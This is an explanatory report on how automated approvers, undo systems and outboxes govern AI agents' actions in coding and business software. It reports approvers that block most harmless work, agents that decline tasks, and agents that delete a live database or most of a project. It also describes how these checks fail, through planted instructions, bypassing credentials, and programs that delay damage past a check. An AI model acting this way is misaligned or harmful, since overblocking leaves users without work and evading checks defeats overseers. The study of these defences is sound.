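From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default (Hall, 2026, *PSA*, 9to5Mac). Anthropic justified the change with attack tests, an analysis of real sessions, and a study in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

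### Browser work, office work and company accounts

The October change took automated approval from programming into tasks such as renewing a subscription. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, acts through a browser and through *connectors*, which link it to programs for email, sales and so on. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how the user's setting for each connector function works in the manual and automatic modes:

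| Setting for the function | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the function as destructive |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the automated check flags it |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses |

The label "Needs approval" is easy to misread because in auto mode the model can give the approval. A manager who wants to see every charge has to choose "Always ask". The manager's answer then replaces the automated check, so nothing else will catch a bad charge if the manager clicks "Allow" without reading.

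In a browser, the approver can see the latest screenshot, which it needs to interpret a click. But a screenshot can contain text an attacker planted on the page, so the browser version loses some of the protection that Claude Code gets from withholding tool results.

Anthropic does not leave some browser actions to the approver. According to the August version of its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude may not make purchases or permanently delete files in any mode, and must always ask before entering potentially sensitive information into a website. For work involving money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, the guide recommends watching closely or returning to manual approval. This is a substantial concession, because a company would most want a dependable check on those actions.

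The move to auto mode has been slower for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. In August Anthropic expected to make auto mode the default for these companies in Claude Code within about a month, but in September its *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as their starting mode. In Cowork, new Enterprise tasks also start in manual mode, except in the side panel of the Chrome browser, where they start in auto mode. Administrators can change that default or remove auto mode.

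Administrators also need to know which rules employees can override. In Claude Code, a developer can add an exception that lifts one of the company's ordinary block rules. A company that never wants an agent to touch its payment records therefore has to write either an absolute prohibition or a fixed rule that applies before the approver sees the action.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April, OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex. It relies more heavily on a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely but cannot reach the internet or change files elsewhere. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that steps in only when the agent asks to cross that boundary, for example to open a new website, or when a function in a connected app requires approval.

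Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user faced three interruptions instead of 720. These figures measure the time saved, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour.

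Besides the user's messages and the agent's actions, the reviewer receives the agent's visible explanations and tool results, which gives it more information than Claude Code's approver. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing information. It could detect from a customer record that subscription 4417 belonged to Maple, but an instruction planted in the same record could also reach it. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded more often against Auto-review than against auto mode, but the two systems were reviewing actions by different underlying models.

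After a denial, OpenAI tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of an exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too.

Sandboxes give less protection in business software. A programming agent can do most of its work on files inside a sandbox, but a charge or an email takes effect in somebody else's system. For connected apps, Auto-review depends partly on labels that mark which functions need approval, and a function with a misleading label could run without review. When Codex operates desktop programs through the screen, it still asks the user for access to each one.

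### Uncertainty as a reason to escalate

Auto mode and Auto-review call on a person after repeated blocks. An agent's own uncertainty could show earlier that help is needed. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses that uncertainty to decide when a small, cheap model operating a computer should hand the task to a larger one.

They first let the small model attempt a set of practice tasks and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, before each task and at every action. They then labelled each state by whether the task or step succeeded. In later tasks, they score a new state h as

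u(h) = d²(h, successes) − d²(h, failures),

where d is the distance from h to the average of each group, adjusted for how the numbers vary together. A high score means that the state looks more like past failures. If the score exceeds a threshold, either at the start or after any action, the larger model takes over for the rest of the task.

The small model then observes the larger one. Every three steps, it generates its own next action. If the small model's own state looks like failure, the system discards the larger model's pending action and has that model choose again with more reasoning.

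On OSWorld, a set of computer-use tests, one small model completed 37.4% of tasks alone. With LEASH it completed 73.7%, handing over 64% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 72.9% when it did everything itself, at 51 cents per task compared with 41 cents for LEASH. The observer appears to help, since success was 67.9% without it, but Wang and colleagues note that they did not isolate its effect.

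However, LEASH is a poor substitute for an approver. In the two models with reported step-by-step accuracy, a failed step scored higher than a successful one only 61% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The small model also hands over to a larger model only after the action that raised the alarm, which is too late if that action sent an email. The score estimates whether the agent will fail, not whether the user gave permission, and an agent can be entirely confident when it charges a card it had no authority to use. A larger model also can't supply a customer's name that the instruction left out.

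## The case for letting the agent act and reversing its mistakes

A person or model that approves each action may have to check a hundred correct ones to stop one or two wrong ones. A company that relies on reversal does extra work only after a mistake. If the agent enters the wrong renewal date, a manager can open the record's history and restore the old date. Approving every such edit would take the manager more time than occasionally fixing one.

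Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people can often judge a finished result more easily than the code or command that will produce it. A sales manager might not understand a script that updates 300 renewal dates, but would notice if the updated list showed them all as 1970. The researchers compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking its recipe, but concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

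Reversal is most reliable where the company controls the data and software saves the old version automatically. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system that saves a file's old contents before any tool writes to it, then groups the copies from each turn into one undo point. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) reports that the data-security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse agents' changes to files, databases and configurations. Snapshots help regardless of what caused the mistake, and nobody has to predict which edit will go wrong. But Rubrik's head of AI warned that bank transfers and other actions outside the company are harder to undo.

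Undo can also make an agent better at its job. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud-computing systems. One agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them if an attempted repair makes the system worse, so that the team can try something else. On two sets of repair problems, STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents. That figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much undo contributed. But an agent that can return to a known state can try a plausible repair without a person having to predict whether it will work.

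Supporters of reversal can still restrict what the agent does. For irreversible actions, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

The earlier formula for the value of a prompt shows how far the argument goes. In the invented renewal example, a $2 prompt stopped being worthwhile once a refund limited the loss to $100. But that assumed somebody always noticed a wrong charge in time to refund it. Let a be the chance that somebody does, R the cost of reversing the mistake, and L the loss if nobody notices. Without a prompt, the expected loss per action is

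p × [a × R + (1 − a) × L].

If p is again 2%, R is $100 and L is $1,200, the expected loss is $2.00 when people notice every wrong charge, $4.20 when they notice 90%, and $13.00 when they notice half. If the manager again catches 70% of wrong charges when asked, the prompt still saves at least $2 unless people would notice more than about 96% of them afterwards. For a small edit, such as a renewal date, where a mistake costs at most $50 even if nobody corrects it, the prompt saves no more than 70 cents.

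### Sagas

Databases have a simpler way to reverse unfinished work. A program can group several changes into a *transaction*, which the database either completes in full or cancels. Until the transaction ends, the database locks the affected records so that nobody else can build on a half-finished change. This works well for a transaction that lasts a fraction of a second, but if an agent spends an hour on a renewal, the locks could stop colleagues in accounts from updating the same customer's record.

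Patil and colleagues' system offers two ways to undo a database change. It can leave the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees an exact reversal but can make other users wait. Or it can complete the change immediately and rely on a reverse operation written by a language model, which may not work as intended.

When a task involves several companies' systems, a shared lock may not be available. A payment processor, for example, won't freeze its accounts while another company's agent edits a customer record. Even when the systems support a shared lock, it adds a lot of overhead, and some network failures make it impossible to obtain, as Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* explains.

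Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed in *Sagas* that a long transaction be split into a sequence of short ones. Each step finishes and releases its locks before the next begins, so other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the steps that succeeded before the failure.

Suppose that steps T₁ to Tₙ have compensating actions C₁ to Cₙ, and step j fails. The system has then completed T₁ to Tⱼ₋₁, and it runs

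Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₂, C₁.

The failed step needs no compensation because its own transaction cancels any partial change. This is less certain with outside services, because a lost acknowledgement can make a completed charge look like a failed one.

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a customer account and then adds a subscription to it, deleting the account first could leave a subscription that belongs to nobody, or the software might block the deletion because the subscription is still active. Cancelling the subscription first avoids both problems.

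Compensation does not put everything back as it was, because other people can act on the result of each step as soon as it finishes. Suppose a saga reserves the last place on a training course for a customer whose card is then declined. Cancelling the reservation puts the place back on sale, but another customer may already have seen "sold out" and booked elsewhere. The system can only reach an acceptable new state, in which the place is free and nobody owes money for it.

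### The renewal as a saga

The subscription renewal has three steps, and the best order runs from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the renewal date | Write the old date back | Decisions by anyone who saw the new date |
| Charge $1,200 | Refund it | Two entries on the statement and a period without the money |
| Email a confirmation | None that recalls the message | The customer has read it |

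If the card is declined at the second step, the system restores the date and the customer never hears about the attempt. If the system had charged the card first, a failure to change the date would have required a refund. If it had sent the email first, the customer would have received confirmation of a renewal that never happened.

The email also needs its own rule for failure. Under a strict saga, a failed email would trigger a refund and cancel a renewal the customer wanted. A sensible designer would have the system retry the email or ask somebody to phone the customer.

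But this arrangement doesn't help if the agent renews the wrong customer's subscription. All three steps then succeed, including the email, so nothing triggers the compensating actions. Most of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's list, such as charging a card without permission, also complete without an error. A refund is still available, but somebody has to notice the mistake and request it.

*Atomix* argues more broadly that sagas work only if every effect that has already reached the outside world can be reversed and has a correct compensating action, and that they can't stop an email from going out.

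### When the agent chooses the steps

In ordinary business software, a programmer knows the steps of a saga in advance and writes a compensating action for each. An operator agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. It might discover an expired card, look for a newer invoice, and update the billing address before trying the charge. A developer can't write a recovery plan for every path the agent might take. Few researchers have built an alternative. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

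Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, bring back the fixed sequence by making the agent plan first. In their main example, a user wants to travel from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back for at most $5,000. A language model proposes itineraries, and the user asks for changes and selects one. SagaLLM then turns that itinerary into five bookings, each with a cancellation as its compensating action, and records which bookings depend on which. It also saves the confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines it would need later. If a booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the earlier ones, paying any cancellation fees, and replans the affected part of the trip.

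The user can therefore correct the itinerary before the agent spends money. Separate validation agents check the plan against limits such as the budget, because models lose track of such details in long tasks. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a wedding-travel problem, a driver had already reached the airport when news came of a traffic accident. The model DeepSeek R1 produced a new schedule in which the driver had not yet set out. An agent that gets past events wrong can't reliably decide what to reverse, so SagaLLM keeps a permanent record outside the model.

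However, these tests are better evidence that such a system is needed than that SagaLLM works. Chang and Geng examined schedules for a family dinner and a wedding, not real bookings with failed cancellations. They describe SagaLLM's consistency as "guaranteed" but do not report how often its rollbacks succeeded.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, let the agent work step by step and build the recovery plan from what it actually did. RAC sits between the agent and its functions and works as follows:

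1. It logs each call and its inputs before the call runs, then records the result or failure.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If retrying doesn't work, a language model looks for another function that could do the job.
4. If that fails too, RAC uses the log to reconstruct which calls the agent completed, then compensates the later ones before the earlier ones they depended on.
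5. It tells the agent what failed and what it reversed.

Suppose one agent has to change a traveller's flight and hotel, and a second agent then has to charge a fee for the change. If the hotel change fails permanently, RAC restores the old flight and records this in the shared context. The second agent can then use that record to determine that it shouldn't charge the fee.

Retrying a payment can charge a customer twice if the acknowledgement of the first attempt was lost, and an agent looking for an alternative could charge a customer's second card after the first is declined. Any alternative therefore needs to stay within the scope of what the original request authorised.

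RAC also has to identify which function reverses which. Developers can list the pairs, or a function's maker can note in its description, for example, that "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight". If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to find the match. RAC must then give the reversing function the right inputs, such as the confirmation number from the original booking.

*POLAR* (2026) objects that with systems such as SagaLLM and STRATUS, people can audit a rollback only after it has run. RAC partly answers this concern when a developer has listed which function reverses each action. A finance manager could then check in advance that the system will reverse a charge by issuing a refund, not by deleting the invoice. If a model picks the function after a failure, nobody can check this beforehand.

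Researchers also disagree about whether permission to act includes permission to reverse. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that allows an action under some condition also allows a compensating action if the condition stops being true. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation for any compensating action. Automatic permission makes recovery faster and seems reasonable for restoring a date the agent has just changed. Separate permission is safer for refunds, because an agent that mistakes a correct charge for an error could otherwise refund it without anyone's approval.

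### How well RAC worked

Perera and colleagues first tested RAC on simulated customer-service tasks with added disruptions. They compared it with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent built in LangGraph, a widely used toolkit. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. SagaLLM had similar results, at 97%, 98% and 100%, while the ordinary agent succeeded in 82%, 90% and 45%.

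These success rates include runs in which the agent declined the task and left no changes behind. Declining may be safe, but someone else then has to do the work. SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, while RAC completed 99%.

On five planning problems whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, RAC's main advantage over SagaLLM was that it used less time and fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes. For one wedding problem, SagaLLM took 646 seconds and used about 250,000 tokens, while RAC took 15 seconds and used 10,000. The ordinary agent also solved all five problems in every run of the main comparison, so these tests could provide little evidence that recovery improves the outcome.

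The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. Two were job-scheduling problems in which a machine broke down, temporarily in one and permanently in the other. After the permanent breakdown, the agent had to stop without leaving unfinished work. In the third task, the agent had to book flights for three people one at a time. The system was set up to reject the third booking, and to succeed the agent then had to cancel the first two. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with the smaller model Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

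| Task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| Three-person booking | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

The booking task is closest to real business recovery because the agent must reverse actions that had succeeded. RAC did this in two of three runs with the smaller model and in none of three with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the poorer results with the stronger model to hallucination, or made-up information. They may be right, but three runs per model are too few to show that one was better. If two of the six runs were going to succeed whichever model RAC used, there would be a one in five chance that both were among the smaller model's three. Both models are also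 now well behind the best available.

RAC recorded 15 compensating actions on the booking task with the smaller model, apparently an average per run, although two cancellations would have been enough. SagaLLM replanned ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations in an extra run of the permanent-breakdown task without the usual limits. In a simulation these waste computing time, but with real customers each could be a refund or a cancellation notice. A recovery system needs a limit on how many actions it can take before a person steps in.

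SagaLLM may also have performed worse in the comparison than its designers intended, because Chang and Geng's published code did not run properly and Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves after getting no reply from them. The RAC results conflict on one planning problem, where RAC succeeded three times out of three in the main comparison but only once out of three in a later table for the same model. The tests support logging what the agent did and keeping the recovery procedure outside its reasoning, but they don't establish how often RAC would succeed in a real business.

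Another limitation is that RAC reverses everything. In the booking task, the correct response was to cancel the two successful bookings, but a user whose colleagues were travelling separately might want to keep them. Perera and colleagues considered partial rollback but left it for future work, partly because it would be hard to add without changing the agent's existing code. Without it, a failed email at the end of a renewal could make RAC refund a correct charge.

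### Actions with no known compensation

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a function, it treats the function as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text. No "unprint" command exists, and stopping the agent with an error whenever it printed something would block a lot of harmless work.

The assumption fails for the subscription email. Suppose the agent sends the confirmation but then fails to update a sales report. RAC refunds the charge and restores the date. It finds no function for recalling the email, so it treats the email as harmless and completes the rollback. The customer still has a message saying the subscription is active, and the agent has no warning that it needs correcting.

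Failing to match an action with a compensating action that exists can be just as misleading. If the payment system calls its refund function "adjust balance", a language model might not identify it as the reverse of "process renewal". RAC would then leave the $1,200 charge in place and treat it as never having needed reversal.

Perera and colleagues point out that no compensation system can reverse an action that has no reverse, but the system can still report what it was unable to reverse. *Atomix* marks an effect with no compensating action as unresolved and shows it to the operator. RAC could skip functions clearly labelled as read-only, compensate where it has a match, and report everything else. The report would include some unnecessary warnings about printed text, but only after a rollback, when somebody probably needs to look at the task anyway.

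Testing a proposed reversal before relying on it can reduce the risk that it is the wrong one for the action. For files and databases, Patil and colleagues' system runs the action and its proposed reversal on a copy, then checks whether the copy has returned to its original state. The copy of a database is a small imitation written by a language model, because copying all the data would take too many resources. This test can catch a reversal that changes the wrong field, but it could miss a problem that occurs only with the company's actual records.

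### Reversal through the screen

An agent that clicks and types has no list of functions to pair with others that reverse them. Pressing "Undo" may reverse the last few keystrokes in a document, but not a submitted form. To reverse a submitted change, the agent has to return to the right page and enter the old value. To refund a payment, it might have to open the payments page, choose the right charge from a list of similar ones, and confirm the amount. The agent could click the wrong row during the repair, just as it could during the original task.

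*Task-State Governance* describes TaskVM, a prototype that plans this kind of reversal. For each task, it keeps three sets of facts: what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the screen currently shows. For a renewal, the new date belongs in the first set and the customer's address in the second. TaskVM accepts the task as complete only if

S_observed ⊨ S_desired and S_observed ⊨ S_preserve,

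where ⊨ means "satisfies". In other words, a fresh view of the screen has to show the new date and an unchanged address. A verifier separate from the agent that did the clicking makes this check, though both use the same underlying model, so they could misread a page in the same way.

When a user asks for a rollback, TaskVM works from its history of completed actions. It reverses simple changes by unticking a box or clearing a draft. If it can only offset an effect, it takes a new action, such as sending a cancellation notice. It marks irreversible effects as locked, and a preview shows the user what the rollback won't repair, whereas RAC's assumption about missing compensations doesn't reveal this damage.

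In an automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two ordinary screen agents, which had no command for restoring anything, failed in all three and all five of their trials. Reversal through a screen is therefore possible, but even a system built for it can fail. In a separate set of 18 harder tasks, TaskVM's only failure was also a rollback, caused by a timing conflict with a signing window.

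This checking makes TaskVM slower. Across 36 tasks, it averaged about nine minutes per task, compared with four for the agent that clicked from screenshots. TaskVM completed 21 tasks correctly, and the other agent completed 18. The extra five minutes may matter little to a company when the agent runs in the background, but a long reversal gives other people more time to act on the mistaken change.

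The researchers also asked 37 people to supervise recordings of agents at work, using both TaskVM and a chat-based interface. People rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat interface. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, 17 times in all, mostly in tasks that did not call for it. Only two used it with the chat interface. By the end of the task, people's own corrections had succeeded in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface. Greater confidence in recovery could be a problem if it leads people to allow riskier actions without making them better at fixing the results.

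TaskVM can also confirm only what an application displays. A booking page may show the new date before the airline has processed the refund, and an error message can appear and disappear between two screenshots. If an agent reverses a $1,200 charge through the screen, the words "Refund requested" don't mean the customer will get the money back. To confirm that, the manager needs the payment processor's record of the refund.

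## The case for holding actions back until their effects are checked

Suppose an agent renews the wrong customer's subscription, and somebody notices while the confirmation email is still in a queue. They can delete the email before it reaches the customer, so nobody has to write an apology or run a recovery plan that might itself fail. Supporters of holding effects back want more of an agent's actions to wait like this so that a checker can inspect them before they reach anyone outside.

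Waiting can also give the checker better evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes "make clean && make". In one project, this command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, the build instructions make it delete the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the request and the command can't tell the two cases apart.

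A sequence of actions can also be wrong even when each step looks right. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and the agent then has to cancel the hotel and abandon a non-refundable flight. Checking both bookings together before sending either would have caught the €100 overspend.

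Even files, which are among the easiest things to restore, are often lost for good. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. Among the cases of actual harm or a demonstrated attack where the outcome was known, 40% were unrecoverable. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the share among all mistakes is probably lower.

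### Narrow permissions and soft deletion

The simplest way to hold an action back is to give the agent no power to complete it. A company might let an agent prepare refunds but not issue them. An access token is a code that authorises a program to act, and the cloud-hosting company Railway lets customers limit a token to one workspace or project, as Abdelwahab describes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

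Limits also have to survive when one agent delegates work to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires that

K_{i+1} ⊆ K_i,

where K_i is the set of permissions held at step i of the chain. Each agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but can't add any. If a manager's agent may refund up to $500, an agent working for it can't refund $1,000, even if planted instructions tell it to.

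Narrow permissions are less useful against mistakes in actions they allow. An agent allowed to charge customers can still charge the wrong one. Permissions that are too tight can also lead users to remove safeguards. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

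*Soft deletion* lets an agent delete something but delays the permanent loss. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume, but when a program sent the request directly, the volume was deleted immediately. After an agent deleted a customer's live database, Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48 hours would apply to both kinds of request. It also began delaying the deletion of backups.

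Soft deletion doesn't require anyone to judge the request in advance, but someone still has to notice the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, the 48-hour recovery period ends before anyone returns to the office.

### Trial runs on a copy

A test copy lets an agent attempt a task without touching the real system. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use business software, intercepts requests meant for services such as Slack and redirects them to an isolated imitation, so the agent's code doesn't have to change.

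When an agent works on files, the user can keep the results of a trial run instead of repeating the task. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately from the user's files until the user reviews and commits them. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent what the command created, modified or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens files outside the project.

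Claude Code was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, but YoloFS was still holding the changes, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code required an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and success rates were almost the same.

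An agent may be a poor judge of its own results. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This supports giving the evidence to a separate checker.

### Running the command before approving it

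Wu and colleagues built such a checker, called Caper, for agents that type commands. It works as follows:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment without internet access, and runs the command there. It withholds the output from the agent.
2. It traces what the command asks the operating system to do and compares the files before and after.
3. It condenses the trace into a report of at most eight kilobytes. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted network connections, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it shows what changed.
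4. A language model receives the user's task, the history, the command and the report. It decides whether the effects fall within what the user asked for.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An allowed command runs only once, so the approver judges its actual result rather than a trial run that might turn out differently when repeated.

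The researchers tested Caper on 682 programming tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which a legitimate request can lead to a leak, a deletion or weakened security. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 19.7% with no approver, and between 14.8% and 21.2% with six existing systems. But the agent safely completed only 48.6% of tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% without an approver. Some of the reduction in harm came from the agent declining or pausing more often and leaving tasks unfinished.

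A second test hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. The table compares versions of the approver that received different evidence.

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command, request and history | 17.6% | 61.8% |
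| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects with a model prevented about as much harm as observing them, with a difference of only four tasks. But the approver tended to reject harmless commands until it could see what they had done. Users would soon switch off an approver that blocks 62% of legitimate work.

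Observed effects can't make up for a weak approver. When a less capable model was the approver, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The main approver did better with only the command and the report than with the full history, letting harm through in 1.0% of tasks and blocking no harmless twins. The user never wanted the hidden damage in this test, so the history could only distract the approver or seem to justify the damage. In other tasks, the approver would need the user's request to know whether the user intended a deletion.

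With YoloFS, which shows the effects to the agent, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That comparison appears to omit the user's final review, an important part of the YoloFS design. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% ended in harm, and replacing its approver with Caper reduced this to 6.9%. Both approvers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result is weak evidence of how auto mode performs on Anthropic's own models. The researchers built the second test themselves and ran each task only once per system.

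In one of the tasks, a user asked the agent to run a database migration with the command "make migrate". Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it, but it also dropped three tables. When Caper ran the same command, its report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked it because it would delete data that had not been backed up. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left all the tables intact.

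The shrinking file was a lucky clue, because the harmful command also compacted the database after dropping the tables. Without compaction, many databases keep the freed space, so the same loss could have left the file size unchanged. A report that counted tables and rows would be more reliable.

Caper added little time or expense. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the isolated run added half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Model fees rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. An agent that issues a hundred commands would still wait five or six minutes. Caper also observes each command only once, so a program that detects the container or delays its damage until after the check could pass.

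### An outbox for outward actions

Caper can restore a container but can't recall a sent email. For actions whose effects leave the system, designers use an *outbox*, which stores each requested action until a check releases it. Atomix holds emails until the task commits, and the agent receives a reply that its email is "queued". In a test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of 500 invalid ones. But developers have to label the actions correctly and supply any check on their content.

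*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole sequence of actions. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each step is routine, but Cordon can trace the message back to the key and block the message, even if the key no longer appears in the text.

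A task T can commit only under three conditions:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

To pass Cordon's check, a task must satisfy the constraints in force at the time, which combine the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Its outward effects must still be in the outbox, and its file changes and deletions must be recoverable. If the task fails, Cordon cancels the messages and discards the changed copy of the files.

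Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky tasks. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but this is less impressive than it looks because the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover: leaked secrets, sensitive edits and mass deletions. To catch a renewal for Maple when the manager had asked for Cedar, a company would need to add a rule comparing the two names.

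Agents did about as well with Cordon as without it on samples of ordinary tasks from two benchmarks. On one benchmark they scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on the other they scored 100% in both cases.

### Permission can expire while an action waits

The longer an action stays in an outbox, the more can change before it is released. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a ten-credit budget with nine credits already spent. An agent asks to spend the last credit, and the system refers the request to a person. While the person is deciding, another agent spends that credit. The first request was within budget when it arrived, but if the system acts on the person's approval without checking again, spending reaches 11. A second check just before release denies the request.

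That check has to cover the approval as well as the record. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to update a support ticket. Somebody replaces the approval before the update goes through, but the ticket hasn't changed. A system that only compares versions of the ticket would let the update proceed.

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes that agents submit every action to a central service as a proposal. The proposal lists the facts and rules the agent relied on, along with the versions of the models and tools it used. If the service finds that anything relevant has since changed, it rejects the proposal and the agent redoes the work from current information. Otherwise, a verifier checks the proposal, and the service records its approval and places the action in an outbox in a single step. A policy change in the short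 gap before the action takes effect doesn't stop it.

Salas tested this on one computer with recorded model outputs. When a specialist model lost its authorisation partway through, the service rejected that model's work in all eight affected tasks and used a replacement to complete each one. Eight unaffected tasks continued as before. When every action passed through the service, 18 approved actions produced 18 effects.

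In another version of the test, agents also had direct credentials for the outside system, and eight more effects occurred without approval. None of them appeared in the service's own records. Comparing those records with the outside system's journal revealed all eight within about 0.13 seconds, but only after they had happened. An outbox therefore depends on narrow permissions, because an agent with the payment system's password can bypass it.

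### Deciding in advance which actions need explicit authorisation

A company can't practically hold back every action, so it has to decide which ones should wait. The five-plane architecture classes each action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable when the company writes its policy. Non-compensable actions need explicit authorisation in that policy. In the renewal, the email would need this authorisation.

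Explicit authorisation can come from the policy instead of a prompt each time. If the policy allowed the agent to send renewal confirmations to the address on file, the agent could send them unattended. Any other email would be blocked because no rule permitted it. The recovery system RAC makes the opposite assumption, treating an action as harmless if no compensating action is known.

The scheme fails if somebody puts an action in the wrong class, and tool makers give companies little help in classifying actions correctly. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Many carry the protocol's standard hints, but the hints have no category for effects that can be offset, and they can't fully express whether a caller can hold an action back or find out whether it happened. Companies must therefore classify many tools themselves. The paper on the architecture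 reports tests of the permission and record-keeping code, but not of whether people classify actions correctly.

On whether permission to act includes permission to reverse, Salas takes the stricter view: current policy may refuse a compensating action.

### Where holding back stops working

Many business services have no realistic test copy, so researchers who evaluate agents often have to build imitations, which leave out much of what can go wrong. *MultiVerse* (2026) imitates the online-shop program Shopify by handling payments and refunds as changes to its own database and producing artificial receipts. A trial renewal in that imitation couldn't reveal that the customer's bank will decline the card. Its version of the marketing program HubSpot records emails without delivering them. *ClawsBench* (2026) checked its imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services against real accounts,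 and had to fix 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks.

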